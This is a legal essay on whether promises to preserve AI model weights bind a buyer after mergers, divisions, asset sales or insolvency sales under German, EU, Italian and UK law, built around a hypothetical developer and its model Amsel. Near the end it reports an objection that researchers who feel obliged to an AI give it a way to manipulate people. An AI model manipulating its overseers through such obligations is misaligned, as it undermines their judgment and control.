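In May 2003 the Italian company SNIA moved its biomedical holdings into a new company called Sorin. SNIA kept its chemicals business, which had polluted three industrial sites over almost a century. The Italian authorities later claimed the cost of the damage and clean-up from SNIA, which went into a form of insolvency administration in 2010. They also claimed against Sorin, which became part of LivaNova in 2015. In 2021 the Milan Court of Appeal ordered LivaNova to pay about €453.6 million, up to the value of the assets Sorin had received.

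In *LivaNova plc v Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the rule on unallocated liabilities covered costs that nobody had been able to determine in 2003, which LivaNova had disputed. A "liability" includes any debt of the dividing company, certain or uncertain, whatever its origin or nature. The event that caused the damage must have happened before the division, but the damage can emerge or be assessed later. Whether harm from later conduct also counts depends on national law. The Court again warned that companies could otherwise reorganise to escape the consequences of what they had done.

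The EU directive did not apply directly because SNIA had transferred only part of its estate. The Court answered the question anyway because Italy had chosen to apply the same rule to partial divisions.

The Italian Supreme Court then ruled that LivaNova was not liable for €157 million of the payments. The company said it would record a liability of €333 million, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-Supreme Court Rules LivaNova Not Liable For 157 Mln Euros Payments* (2025). The court also sent the case back to Milan for a final decision on costs and damages, Reuters' *LivaNova PLC Faces Ongoing Legal Battle Over Environmental Liabilities* reports.

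A company that takes over part of another can be liable for harm caused by the parts it did not take. Sorin received a company's biomedical holdings and none of its chemical plants, yet Sorin's successor, LivaNova, had to pay for pollution from those plants because the division plan had not dealt with it.

The judgment's broad definition of a liability helps the foundation. If Lindner split into two companies and its plan omitted the promise about Amsel, the foundation could argue that both companies were bound. The companies might reply that any deletion would be conduct after the division, which *LivaNova* leaves to national law. The foundation's better answer is that its claim comes from a contract Lindner made before the division, even if the breach happens afterwards. But a company that never received the weights cannot preserve them, so in practice it could owe only compensation.

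### Joint liability for five years

Under section 133 of Germany's UmwG, every company that takes part in a division is jointly and severally liable for debts that the dividing company incurred beforehand, even when the plan clearly allocates them to one company. A company to which the plan did not allocate a debt is liable only if the debt falls due within five years of the announcement of the division. The creditor must also obtain a judgment, start legal proceedings or take a similar formal step within that time, unless the company acknowledges the debt in writing. For occupational pensions, the period is ten years.

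Suppose Lindner hives down its current business, including all its model weights, into a new company, Amsel Betrieb GmbH. Under the plan, Lindner's promise to the foundation stays with Lindner. The register announces the division on 1 March 2027. If Amsel Betrieb deletes the first version of Amsel in June 2030, the foundation can claim compensation from either company, but to claim from Amsel Betrieb it must take formal steps against that company before March 2032. If Amsel Betrieb deletes it in 2033 instead, the foundation can normally claim only from Lindner, which transferred the weights six years earlier.

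It is less clear whether the foundation could use section 133 to prevent a deletion in 2030. Joint liability works easily for money, because either company can pay. A duty not to delete files may mean something different for each company, since only one of them holds the files. The foundation could argue that Amsel Betrieb shares the whole obligation, and Amsel Betrieb could reply that it shares only the financial consequences of a breach.

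Section 133 leaves in force the rule about business names in section 25 of the Commercial Code. If Amsel Betrieb continued Lindner's business under Lindner's name without registering an exclusion, the foundation might have a claim under section 25 that lasted beyond the five years.

### Highly personal obligations

Some obligations are so personal that they do not pass even by universal succession. If a portrait painter dies with a commission unfinished, her heir must repay any advance but does not have to paint the portrait, because the customer wanted the painter's own work.

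It is harder for a company to owe something highly personal, because its managers, staff and owners can all change without affecting its contracts. German courts have faced this question with the managers of apartment buildings, who handle the owners' money and hold an office that depends on trust. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that a management company's office and contract pass to the company that absorbs it in a merger. Three weeks earlier, the Munich Higher Regional Court had held that a spin-off did not change the manager (both judgments are printed in the notaries' journal DNotZ, 2014).

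The BGH later went further in the case of a sole trader who managed buildings and had hived down his business into a GmbH. Haufe's *Der Verwalterbrief* (2021) reports that the court held his office was not highly personal, although owners in that position chose a named person and get a company instead. If that relationship is not too personal to pass, many of a company's obligations will not be either.

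Whether a highly personal obligation passes depends on whether the old company survives. The old company still exists after a spin-off or a hive-down and can go on owing the obligation, but it ceases to exist in a merger, so nobody would owe the obligation if it didn't pass. Rieble pointed out that the old company would then have to go into liquidation to deal with such obligations, which a merger is supposed to avoid. Courts therefore have a good reason to find that an obligation passes in a merger, even if they would leave the same obligation behind in a spin-off.

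The German legislature has also removed an obstacle to divisions. When Rieble was writing in 1997, section 132 UmwG preserved general rules against transferring particular rights and obligations, which could keep an item out of a division. The official translation on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's website for legislation, lists section 132 as repealed. Companies can now move much more by division, although highly personal obligations remain an exception.

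### An injunction that stayed behind

A recent Frankfurt decision appears to point the other way. A company had won a final injunction against a competitor, which then spun off the part of its business that had committed the violations. Another company absorbed that part, and the first company wanted to enforce its injunction against the new operator.

On 15 September 2025, in case 6 W 115/25, the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court refused to let the creditor enforce the injunction against the new operator. Section 727 of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets a creditor enforce an existing court order against the debtor's legal successor. According to Rödl, the court held that the new operator was not a successor for this purpose, even though it had taken over the relevant business, because the duty under the injunction was personal to the original company. Joint liability under section 133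 did not change this, and the creditor would have to obtain a new order against the new operator.

The decision would be worrying if every duty not to do something were personal, but German courts have held buyers to a seller's contractual promise to refrain. Rödl's summary nevertheless describes a duty to refrain as inseparable from the company that owes it, especially when a court has imposed it. An injunction of this kind is rightly treated differently from a contractual promise, because it depends on the danger that a particular company will repeat its own wrong. In 2007 the BGH held that this danger does not pass even to a company that absorbs the wrongdoer in a merger, because it depends on the facts about each company. A contractual promise does not depend on any such danger, so Lindner would owe the foundation its promise even if it had never thought of deleting a model.

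The Frankfurt court left open whether an injunction could be enforced against the absorbing company after a merger. In the BGH's *II ZR 202/25*, creditors had obtained orders against a British limited company that lost its legal capacity in Germany after Brexit. The BGH upheld a decision that the company's sole shareholder had succeeded to its debts and that section 727 allowed enforcement against him. So creditors can enforce an existing order against someone who succeeds to the debtor's whole estate. An injunction may still be different because it is tied to one company's conduct.

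The Frankfurt decision could cause the foundation practical difficulties even if its contract passes. Suppose the foundation had already won an order forbidding Lindner to delete Amsel, and Lindner then spun off the business that holds the weights. The foundation would have to go back to court before it could enforce the order against the new holder, which might delete the files in the meantime. German courts can grant urgent interim orders within days, but the foundation would first have to learn about the spin-off.

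### Is a promise to preserve a model personal?

No court has decided whether a promise to preserve an AI model is highly personal, but the promise to the foundation probably is not, since any company that holds the files can fulfil it. The promise is also closely tied to an asset that passes with the business. If managing other people's money and buildings is not too personal to pass in a hive-down, keeping a file is unlikely to be.

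Weber could argue that the foundation had trusted Lindner in particular, perhaps because of its security record or its views on the welfare of models. That might give the foundation a reason to object to Weber, but it is a poor reason to release Weber from the promise, because the foundation would then have no promise at all.

Other commitments are more personal. Keeping a promise to interview a model before retiring it requires people who can run the model and ask sensible questions, but a buyer with the weights and some of the staff could do it. If a company promised that a named researcher would review each model's treatment every year, another company that did not employ her could not perform the promise in the same way. A general promise to work out the terms of a relationship with a model would be even harder to pass on, if it created an obligation at all.

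The wording of a promise can also decide whether it survives a merger. A promise that lasts only for the developer's lifetime as a company may end by its own terms, even if it is not highly personal. Lindner could avoid this by stating that the promise binds its legal successors. That statement would make Lindner's intent clear in a merger, but it would not bind the buyer in an asset sale.

### Choosing between a sale and a division

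An asset sale never triggers universal succession, even if the buyer agrees in the contract to take over "all assets and liabilities". Universal succession takes away each creditor's right to refuse a new debtor, so only legislation can authorise it. In Germany, parties who want universal succession must use a procedure in the UmwG or another statute.

But a seller can often reach the same commercial result through a division or an asset sale. Schweitzer calls a division a functional substitute for an asset sale and says companies often use divisions to prepare part of a business for sale. Suppose Weber wants to pay cash for Lindner's business. Lindner can hive the business down into a new company, receive the shares in that company, and sell them to Weber. The hive-down transfers the contracts to the new company without the other parties' consent, and they stay there when Weber buys the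 shares.

The table shows where Amsel's weights and the promise about them would be after several transactions under German law. It assumes that the promise is binding and not highly personal.

| Transaction | Who holds the weights | Who owes the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset sale that does not mention the promise | Weber | Lindner, unless a rule such as section 25 also binds Weber |
| Merger of Lindner into Weber | Weber | Weber |
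| Hive-down of the weights and the promise | New company | New company, with Lindner jointly liable for five years |
| Hive-down of the weights without the promise | New company | Lindner, with the new company jointly liable for five years |
| Split-up with a plan that omits the promise | The company named in the plan | All the recipient companies |

Lindner would have good reason to choose a hive-down if it had thousands of customer contracts, since it would not need each customer's consent. Weber might still insist on an asset sale, because in a hive-down it would be buying a company that is jointly liable for Lindner's other old debts, including ones unrelated to the business Weber wants. A division also takes longer, because it needs a plan, shareholder approval and registration.

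The promise about Amsel would rarely affect this choice, because it is worth so little beside the customer contracts and the unknown debts. Where the promise ended up would usually depend on those larger concerns. But a seller and buyer who wanted to get rid of it could use an asset sale and leave it out, or divide the company, separate the promise from the weights and wait five years. Lindner could even sell the weights to a third company shortly before merging into Weber, which would then be bound by a promise about files it had never received.

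The foundation could guard against all of these with a clause in its original contract. Lindner would promise not to transfer the weights, by sale or by division, unless the recipient also accepted the duty to preserve them. If Lindner broke that promise in an asset sale, the buyer would still own the weights, but the contract could require Lindner to pay a heavy penalty. If Lindner merged into Weber, Weber would inherit the clause and have to follow it in any later sale.

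## What survives a sale by an insolvent company?

A developer that cannot pay its debts may have to sell its business in insolvency proceedings. Its old models are then especially at risk, because there may be no money to store them and the buyer is less likely to inherit promises about them. EU law lets a buyer avoid taking on employment obligations in some of these sales. German courts do not apply the rule on business names to insolvency sales, and a new EU directive will let buyers buy some failed businesses free of debts.

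### The exception in Article 5

Articles 3 and 4 of the Acquired Rights Directive normally protect staff when a business is sold. Thompsons' *Pre-pack* explains that Article 5 removes this protection when the seller is in bankruptcy or similar proceedings that aim to liquidate its assets, meaning to turn them into money for its creditors. A public authority must also supervise the proceedings, either directly or through an insolvency practitioner it has authorised.

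Member states can opt out of this exception. In Germany, employment contracts pass to the buyer even when an insolvency administrator sells the business, but the labour courts do not hold the buyer liable for wages the seller owed before the proceedings opened.

Article 5(2) allows milder changes when the employment rules do apply to an insolvent seller. A country can leave earlier employment debts with the seller if a guarantee fund gives the staff the minimum protection EU law requires. It can also let employee representatives agree to new terms meant to save jobs by helping the business survive. Article 5(4) requires member states to stop companies from misusing insolvency proceedings to deprive employees of their rights.

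The full exception therefore depends on whether the purpose of the proceedings is liquidation or rescue. This can be hard to decide, because selling a working business often pays creditors the most and also keeps the business going.

### Sales prepared before bankruptcy

The question has come up most often with pre-packs, in which a failing company negotiates the sale privately before formal proceedings open and completes it almost immediately after they do. This gives customers and staff less time to leave.

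Estro, a large Dutch childcare company, used a pre-pack in 2014 to sell much of its business to Smallsteps, a new company connected with Estro's main shareholder. The administrator dismissed all 3,600 staff, and Smallsteps rehired 2,600 of them, according to the Law Gazette. The trade union FNV sued on behalf of four employees who lost their jobs, according to DutchNews.nl's *European court tears up pre-pack bankruptcy deal, backs workers* (2017).

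The Court of Justice ruled for the workers in *Smallsteps* (2017). According to its summary, *Employees’ rights in the event of transfers of undertakings*, a pre-pack can count as bankruptcy proceedings because the sale takes effect after the company is bankrupt. But this pre-pack was not ultimately aimed at liquidating the business, so the staff kept their rights. The Court also found that no public authority had properly supervised the preparation of the sale, because the future administrator had no formal powers at that stage.

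The next case involved an open attempt to rescue a company. On 23 April 2012 a court in Hasselt, Belgium, began a judicial reorganisation of Echo NV at the company's request, according to PwC Legal's *The Plessers saga has come to an end*. Another company, Prefaco, took over the business and about two thirds of the staff, but not Ms Plessers, one of Echo's workers. Belgian law let the buyer choose which employees to keep.

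In *Christa Plessers v PREFACO NV and Belgische Staat* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a buyer cannot choose which employees to take on when the proceedings aim to keep all or part of the business going. A Belgian court later held the state liable to Ms Plessers but awarded her only €1,000, because Prefaco had given technical, organisational and economic reasons for not taking her on (Eubelius' *Cherry picking of employees in a reorganisation by transfer under judicial authority*).

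Employers did better in *Heiploeg* (2022). Heiploeg, a Dutch shrimp processor, went bankrupt in 2014 after a pre-pack (VBK, *Definitief oordeel van de Hoge Raad in de Heiploeg zaak*, 2023). Its banks had refused to finance its cartel fine of about €27 million. The buyer hired roughly two thirds of the staff on worse terms.

The Court of Justice held that the exception can cover a pre-pack if bankruptcy is inevitable and the main aim is to pay creditors as much as possible. Judges must check that aim in each case (Altius' *Heiploeg's impact on Belgian insolvency law*). Legislation must also govern the procedure. Dutch pre-packs did not meet this condition because they rested only on court practice, which the Court thought too uncertain.

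*Heiploeg* and *Smallsteps* concerned almost the same Dutch procedure. They differed mainly in how the Dutch courts described the procedure's aim when they referred the cases, so a buyer's obligations can depend on how a national judge interprets the purpose of a deal.

*Wibra*, decided on 3 April 2025, concerned Wibra België, a Belgian discount chain that was in serious difficulty when it began a judicial reorganisation in 2020. It agreed to sell part of its business, but the court did not approve the agreement and the company went bankrupt. The trustees in bankruptcy then made the sale, and the buyer kept 183 of the 439 employees.

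The exception can apply even if the sale carries out an agreement the company made before bankruptcy, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets derogation from rules*. HSI (2025), a German labour law institute, says it applies only if the bankruptcy really aims at liquidation, a public authority supervises it, and the company is not using it abusively. The earlier rescue attempt did not matter in itself, because the sale took place in the bankruptcy.

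Suppose a developer in Brussels had promised in its staff contracts never to delete its old models' weights. If a buyer acquired the business in a reorganisation like Echo's, the promise would probably pass with the staff. If the developer instead went bankrupt and its trustees sold the business, the buyer could choose which researchers to hire and leave the promise out of their new contracts.

### Rescue and liquidation in the UK

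Regulation 8 of TUPE also distinguishes between liquidation and rescue. If an insolvency practitioner is supervising proceedings aimed at liquidating the seller's assets, employment contracts do not pass automatically to the buyer, and the special protection against dismissal does not apply. If the proceedings have another aim, the contracts pass, but the buyer gets some relief.

UK law makes it easier to tell which rule applies. In *Key2Law v De'Antiquis* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that administration, the main rescue procedure, never counts as liquidation for this purpose, even if the administrator intends from the start to sell the business immediately. The law requires an administrator to consider rescuing the company first, and the judges wanted employees and buyers to know their position without investigating the administrator's intentions. A buyer in a British pre-pack administration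 therefore normally takes on the staff.

The relief concerns money the seller already owes. The state's National Insurance Fund pays some of it, including up to eight weeks of unpaid wages and six weeks of holiday pay, subject to a weekly cap. The buyer becomes liable only for what the fund does not cover. Ms Rao, the London researcher on £78,000 a year, earns £1,500 a week, about twice the cap. If her employer went into administration owing her £6,500 for September, the fund would pay roughly half and the buyer would owe the rest.

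Regulation 9 also allows employee representatives to agree to changes that would otherwise be void, if the changes are designed to save jobs by ensuring the business survives. In an administration, representatives could therefore give up a clause about model weights on Ms Rao's behalf. The buyer would still have to explain how dropping the clause saved jobs. This would be difficult if storage cost a few hundred pounds a month, but much easier if the only bidder refused to buy the business with the clause in place.

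### Buying from an insolvent German company

If Weber bought Lindner's business from an insolvency administrator, it could keep the business name without becoming liable under section 25 of the German Commercial Code, even if it registered no exclusion. It could then delete the first version of Amsel and owe the foundation nothing under that section.

The section does not contain this exception, which the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) derives from the purpose of insolvency law. An administrator has to get the best price for all the creditors, and few bidders would pay much for a business that came with all the debts that had ruined it. The exception applies only after the court has opened insolvency proceedings. If a company sells its business a week earlier, the buyer can still be liable, even if the company's insolvency looks certain.

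On 3 December 2019 (II ZR 457/18), the BGH extended the exception to self-administration, in which the company's own management stays in charge and a court-appointed supervisor monitors it. The court did so even though the managers who sell the business may have run up its debts and may prefer a buyer they know. It thought it was enough that the sale has the same purpose as one by an administrator and that German law gives the supervisor and the creditors ways to control it.

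The BGH had reached the opposite result on 23 October 2013 (VIII ZR 423/12), applying section 25 to someone who carried on an insolvent company's business without buying it from the administrator. The exception exists to help the administrator get a good price, and in this case there was no sale.

That ruling could matter for AI developers because weights are easy to copy. Suppose Lindner went bankrupt, and a founder reopened the business under nearly the same name, with the old customers and a copy of Amsel that the administrator had never sold. The founder could be liable for Lindner's debts, and the foundation could argue that those debts included the promise not to delete Amsel. The administrator would probably also sue over the copy.

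### The EU's new insolvency directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/799* (2026) sets common EU rules for pre-packs. It dates from 30 March 2026 and took effect on 21 April. Member states have until 22 January 2029 to put it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Harmonising certain aspects of insolvency law*.

Under the directive, an independent monitor helps to find a buyer or supervises the search before the insolvency proceedings open. A court or other authority then normally authorises the sale, although member states can leave this to the creditors. Under Article 31, the buyer must receive the business free of debts and liabilities unless it expressly agrees to take them on. This does not apply to employment obligations affected by the sale or to contracts that pass under Article 30.

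Article 30 assigns certain contracts to the buyer without the other party's consent. Both sides must still have obligations to perform, and suspending the contract must be enough to bring the business to a standstill. The rule does not apply if the buyer competes with the other party. Member states can require consent for some types of contract, and can let a party that would suffer unfair prejudice end its contract on at least three months' notice. Article 30 would be a considerable change in Belgium, where Chambers reports that a pre-pack buyer must get the consent of customers and suppliers or negotiate new contracts.

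If Weber bought Lindner's business in such a pre-pack, Lindner's contract for the computers that run its current model would probably pass to Weber. The foundation's contract probably would not, because even if the foundation paid €20,000 a year for storage, the business could carry on without storing a retired model. If the foundation had paid everything in advance, its contract would also fail the first condition, as it would under the similar Italian rule. Weber would be bound by the foundation's contract only if it expressly agreed to be.

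The directive is less clear about employees. Article 22 treats the sale phase as bankruptcy for the purposes of the Acquired Rights Directive when the proceedings "could end in the liquidation of the debtor". The preamble cites *Heiploeg* and refers only to pre-packs whose primary objective is to pay creditors as much as possible. *Employees' protection under the EU Pre-pack Directive after the Trilogue* (2025) argues that staff will still transfer when a pre-pack does not aim at liquidation, notably in sales to related parties. *Smallsteps* supports that view, as does the new directive's statement that it leaves workers' existing rights unaffected. A buyer could reply that Article 22 is worded more broadly than the preamble. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

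The directive could also undo a late attempt to protect a model. A failing developer might give a foundation copies of its weights and enough money to store them. Article 8 requires member states to allow challenges to gifts that harm creditors and were made in the 12 months before the request to open insolvency proceedings. Giving away the money would clearly harm creditors. Giving away the copies might too, since bidders could offer less for weights that somebody else also held. Countries can set longer periods, and Germany already allows challenges to most gifts made in the previous four years. A developer that wants its models to outlive it should make these arrangements while it can still pay its debts.

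### Who gains from a debt-free sale?

Suppose Lindner owes €10 million, and Weber would pay €4 million for the business without its debts. Every unsecured creditor would then receive 40% of its claim. If the law instead made Weber pay €2 million of supplier debts in full, Weber would offer only €2 million for the business. The other creditors, owed €8 million, would share that €2 million and receive 25% of their claims. If Weber had to pay all the debts, it would not buy the business, and selling the computers and the weights separately might raise only €1 million.

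The new directive relies on this argument. According to its preamble, debt-free sales attract buyers and raise prices, and creditors should be paid from the proceeds. The argument is strong for ordinary debts, because any rule that favours one group of creditors reduces what the others receive.

Creditors do not enter insolvency on equal terms. A bank can take security over the company's assets, and an essential supplier can refuse to serve the buyer until someone pays its old invoices. Employees and small customers can seldom do either. DutchNews.nl reported criticism that pre-packs abandon staff and suppliers, and that companies use them to force through reorganisations.

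The Netherlands has been considering a bill to strengthen employees' rights when a bankrupt business is sold. A second public consultation began in May 2024, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, has since criticised the bill. The law firm CMS argued in its response to the consultation that the bill would leave employees and other victims of a bankruptcy worse off. That could happen if buyers withdrew and all the jobs were lost, but a rule that cost buyers little would be unlikely to have this effect.

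The price argument is weaker for a promise to keep a file. If storing Amsel cost €5,000 a year, Weber might set aside €100,000 to cover it indefinitely and reduce its offer to €3.9 million. The other creditors would receive about 39% instead of 40%, so a supplier owed €20,000 would lose about €200. Weber would reduce its offer much more if it wanted to delete Amsel for legal reasons, such as a copyright dispute over its training data.

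The other creditors could still object that the foundation would get everything it was promised while they lost most of their money. But a 40% payout would give a supplier part of what it was owed, whereas the foundation could receive its 40% and still lose the model. German insolvency law puts an estimated money value on claims that are not for money, so if the administrator valued the foundation's claim at €50,000, the foundation would receive €20,000. The model cannot bargain for security or file a claim, so it depends entirely on people who can.

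If one company bid €4 million and would delete Amsel, and another bid €3.9 million and would keep it, the administrator would normally have to accept the higher bid under present law. The new directive's preamble lets member states require the monitor to consider the public interest as well as the price, which could help if a country thought preserving models was in the public interest. Otherwise the foundation's best chance might be to make up the €100,000 difference, or to offer the administrator money for a copy of the weights.

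## Which legal forms of a commitment about an AI model would reach the buyer?

These rules only transfer obligations that already exist. If a developer had no legal obligation to preserve a model, the buyer would be free to delete it, even after a merger. Whether such an obligation exists depends first on the form of the commitment. A promise to keep a model's weights could appear on the developer's website, in a contract with a foundation or in a message to the model, but only the contract would clearly give someone a right to enforce it.

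### Is a public pledge an obligation?

In Germany, a promise that nobody has accepted is usually not binding. Under section 311 of the *German Civil Code*, a person can take on an obligation only by contract, unless a statute provides an exception. Lawyers argued about this rule for much of the nineteenth century, as Bromme (2024) recounts in *Preisausschreiben*, a study of prize competitions. Savigny, the leading German jurist of his time, thought that nobody could sue on an unaccepted promise. Others saw no reason why a promise should depend on a second person's agreement. The first draft of the Code stated that an unaccepted promise was not binding unless the law provided otherwise, and the final text reached much the same result by requiring a contract.

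Bromme gives two main reasons for requiring acceptance. It helps to separate binding promises from statements of intent, and it prevents anyone from becoming a creditor without having a say. The second reason has little force here, since a foundation that cares about AI models would be glad to have the claim. In 1929 the legal scholar Philipp Heck called the requirement an anachronism for a similar reason. But the first reason matters for pledges about AI, because companies publish many statements about their values and plans, and readers cannot easily tell which ones a company expects a court to enforce.

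Someone who wanted to enforce a pledge could argue that it was an offer that readers had accepted. A court would ask whether a reasonable reader would think the company meant to give them a legal claim. Anthropic wrote that it was "committing" to preserve weights, and its promise is precise. However, it addressed the text to nobody in particular, asked for nothing in return and named nobody who can enforce it. A German court would probably treat a similar pledge as a statement of company policy.

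German law enforces one kind of promise to the public. Under section 657, anyone who publicly offers a reward for doing something must pay the person who does it. The promise is a unilateral act, not a contract, according to teaching slides from Universität Bonn (2015). In 1903 Georg Dasbach, a Catholic priest and politician, offered 2,000 guilders to anyone who could prove that Jesuits taught that the end justifies the means. A former Jesuit sued for the money and lost.

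A pledge to keep a model's weights is not a promise of a reward, because nobody has to do anything to earn it. A developer could turn the pledge into one by offering €100,000 to the first person who proves that the developer has deleted the last copy of a released model. The developer would also have to waive its right under section 658 to withdraw the offer. Otherwise, it could cancel the reward the day before deleting the files.

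Under section 518, a promise to make a gift binds the giver only if a notary has recorded it, although a gift already handed over is valid without a notary. IWW's *Schenkung unter der Auflage zu spenden*, written for charities, applies the same requirement to gifts that the recipient must partly donate. A developer that announced on its website that it would give a model €50,000 of computing every year would not be bound, both because no notary recorded the promise and because the model cannot be a party to a contract.

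A pledge that isn't an obligation can still have some legal effect. German competition law lets competitors and consumer associations take action against misleading advertising. If a buyer deleted the old models but left the seller's pledge on the website, those groups could probably make the buyer remove the page, but they could not make it restore the models.

Under Scots law, a serious promise can bind the person who makes it even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return, and a business does not have to put it in writing. If a developer in Edinburgh promised a named foundation that it would keep a model's weights, the promise could bind the developer even if the foundation never replied. The developer must have intended to bind itself, and someone must be able to enforce the promise. It is unclear who could enforce a pledge to the public, and nobody could enforce a pledge to the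 models. After an asset sale, even a binding promise would usually bind the seller and not the buyer.

### A contract with a foundation

The most reliable solution is to make the promise to someone who can sue to enforce it. A foundation is a good choice because it does not resign, retire or die, and its founders can make preserving models one of its purposes. In Germany a developer can even set up the foundation on its own, because this is one of the legal acts that, according to Bromme, need no second party.

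The contract is safer if the foundation gives something in return. A promise to store a file for nothing is not obviously a gift, but people could dispute whether it needed a notary and whether the developer seriously meant to bind itself. If the foundation pays even a modest annual fee, the agreement looks like an ordinary storage contract. The contract should also let the foundation check every year that the files are intact, because otherwise it may learn about a deletion too late.

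A penalty clause makes the contract much stronger, because the foundation does not have to prove a financial loss. Under section 339, if the debtor promised not to do something, the penalty falls due when the debtor does it. Stating a sum also helps the buyer's lawyers notice a promise about old files that they might otherwise miss.

A fixed penalty amount is useful even if the buyer is not bound. Suppose Lindner, the Munich developer of the Amsel model, sells its business to Weber and then wants to pay the sale price out to its shareholders and close. German law requires a private limited company in liquidation to call on its creditors to come forward and to wait a year before distributing its assets. If a debt is disputed or cannot be settled yet, the company must give the creditor security before it distributes anything. A foundation with a €2 million penalty clause can say how much security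 it wants, while one with only a bare promise would first have to put a value on an old model.

Besides restricting transfers of the weights, the contract could make Lindner pay if the last copy disappears, even if a later owner deletes it. The contract should also allow deletion when the law requires it, since no foundation could enforce a duty to break the law.

### A gift to the developer

A donor can get a similar result by giving the developer a gift with a charge attached, which is a duty the recipient accepts along with the gift. Under section 525, once the donor has made the gift, they can demand that the developer carry out the charge. Becker (2019), in *§ 525 Schenkung unter Auflage*, notes that the donor must be able to prove both the charge and the gift, so a sensible donor would put the terms in writing.

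A charge can serve a purpose without giving the beneficiary any rights, which makes it attractive for commitments to an AI model. People already use charges to protect animals. Schweizer Hunde Magazin's *Hunde sind keine Geschenke* (2011) advises anyone in Switzerland who gives away a dog to add a written charge on how the new owner must keep it. According to Stadt Gerlingen's *Auflage*, a German will can use a charge to require an heir to look after the dead person's pet, or not to sell a piece of land for a certain time. These duties are legally binding because a person can enforce them, even though the animal or the land has no claim.

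Suppose a philanthropist gives Lindner €300,000 on the condition that it keeps the first version of Amsel, and the two agree that the money will pay for storage at €5,000 a year, enough for sixty years. If Lindner deletes the weights after ten years, the donor can ask for money back under section 527, to the extent that Lindner should have spent it on the charge. The claim would be for about €250,000.

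The donor loses this right if someone else is entitled to demand performance of the charge, as Becker explains in *§ 527 Nichtvollziehung der Auflage*. A donor who gives a foundation its own right to sue therefore gives up the right to reclaim the money. This is probably worth it for a donor who mainly wants to save the model, because a foundation can keep enforcing the charge long after the donor has lost interest or died.

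After the donor's death, a public authority can also enforce the charge if it is in the public interest. In Bavaria, *Art. 69 Vollziehung von Auflagen* gives this task to the authority responsible for the interest in question, or to a public body such as a public-law foundation if the interest falls within its work. A university or state archive might accept that an early language model has historical value. An authority would be harder to persuade that keeping the model for the model's own sake was in the public interest.

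A charge can also require the recipient to pass the gift on to someone else. In the BGH's *Schenkungsvertrag* (2023), a man gave a property to his son in 1995. In 2008 the son agreed before a notary to transfer it to his three children no later than his death. He died in 2017 without doing so, and two of the children sued. The BGH held that the 2008 charge could be valid and could give the children their own claim. It sent the case back because the lower court had wrongly found the same duty in the 1995 contract.

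The BGH also explained that a duty the son had not performed would pass to his heirs. A company that absorbs Lindner in a merger should likewise take over a charge Lindner had accepted. In an asset sale, the charge would remain Lindner's debt and would not attach to the weights, so Weber would not owe it unless another rule made Weber liable. A donor who foresaw this could require Lindner to give an archive a copy of the weights before selling its business.

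This kind of arrangement would suit a small company or a university spin-off better than a large developer, because few philanthropists want to give money to a company that can raise billions from investors. But a gift does not have to be money, and a developer might accept a charge in return for a valuable dataset.

### People who hold promises for an AI

Some AI safety researchers want people to hold promises on an AI's behalf. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would decide with the AI how to spend the money set aside for it, for example on a cause the AI favoured. It expects that it might be hard to bind the trustees legally to this role, so it would also choose them carefully.

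*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) instead has the developer sign a separate contract with each of several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI turns out to have been safe and useful. The person then promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. If the developer does not pay, the person can sue and spend the damages in the same way.

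The public recommendation is meant to give the developer something in return for its promise, because American and English courts generally don't enforce a promise made for nothing in return. In Germany, it would support the argument that the contract was an exchange, so the developer's promise did not need to be notarized.

Nardo acknowledges that no court would enforce the person's promise to the AI. Under the proposal, the AI would trust people such as the philosopher Toby Ord or Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, instead of the developer. Nardo thinks most of the credibility would come from these people's record of keeping promises, and less from the legal mechanism.

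This is a weakness when a business changes hands, because a creditor can release a debtor, and the buyer could offer the promise-holder money to drop the promise. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, asked in a reply to Nardo what would stop a laboratory from settling quietly. Signing contracts with several people helps, because the buyer would have to settle with all of them. But when one of those people dies, the claim passes to heirs who have made no promise to the AI.

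Another reply to Nardo suggested paying the money at the start to an escrow agent, who would release it once the promise-holders confirmed that the AI had kept its side. The promise-holders would not be tempted to keep the money, and the payment would be protected if the developer were sold, because the AI would no longer depend on the developer's owner for it. Software customers often ask an independent agent to hold a copy of the source code in case the supplier fails. An agent could hold a model's weights on the same terms, if the developer trusted it to keep them secret.

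Stephen Fowler objected to such promises, arguing that if researchers feel obliged to an AI, they give it another way to manipulate people. This objection is stronger against paying an AI money that it can direct than against storing its weights, which gives it no influence over anyone. An AI may also be unable to check whether a contract exists, because the developer controls much of what it sees. A promise-holder cannot fully solve this problem, since the developer could fake the promise-holder's messages too.

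### Five promises and six deals

Suppose Lindner has grown to 120 employees and sells its business to Weber for €80 million. It has made five commitments:

- It owes its staff €400,000 in bonuses.
- It has pledged on its website to keep the weights of every model it has released.
- It has put the same promise in all 120 employment contracts.
- It has made the same promise to a foundation, and must pay the foundation €2 million if anyone deletes the last copy of a model's weights.
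- It has promised Amsel €50,000 of computing a year to use as it likes.

Weber receives the weights and the staff in every deal. In the division, Lindner moves its business into a new company and sells that company's shares to Weber. The division plan leaves the foundation contract with Lindner. The table shows whether Weber, or the new company it owns, would be bound under German law. The answers about models are inferences, since no court has decided these questions.

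| Deal | Staff bonuses | Online pledge | Promise in staff contracts | Foundation contract | Promise to Amsel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asset sale, name kept | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Probably | No |
| Asset sale, name kept, liability excluded by registration | Yes | Probably not | Probably | No | No |
| Asset sale, name dropped | Yes | Probably not | Probably | No | No |
| Sale by an insolvency administrator | No | Probably not | Unclear | No | No |
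| Division | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Partly, for five years | No |
| Merger | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |

The bonuses reach Weber in every deal except the insolvency sale. Registering an exclusion doesn't prevent this, because it affects only the liability that comes with the business name, and the bonuses pass with the employment contracts. In the insolvency sale, the labour courts would free Weber from bonuses earned before the proceedings opened, and the staff would have to claim those from the insolvent estate. State insolvency pay covers only earnings from the last three months before the proceedings, so it might not help much with an annual bonus.

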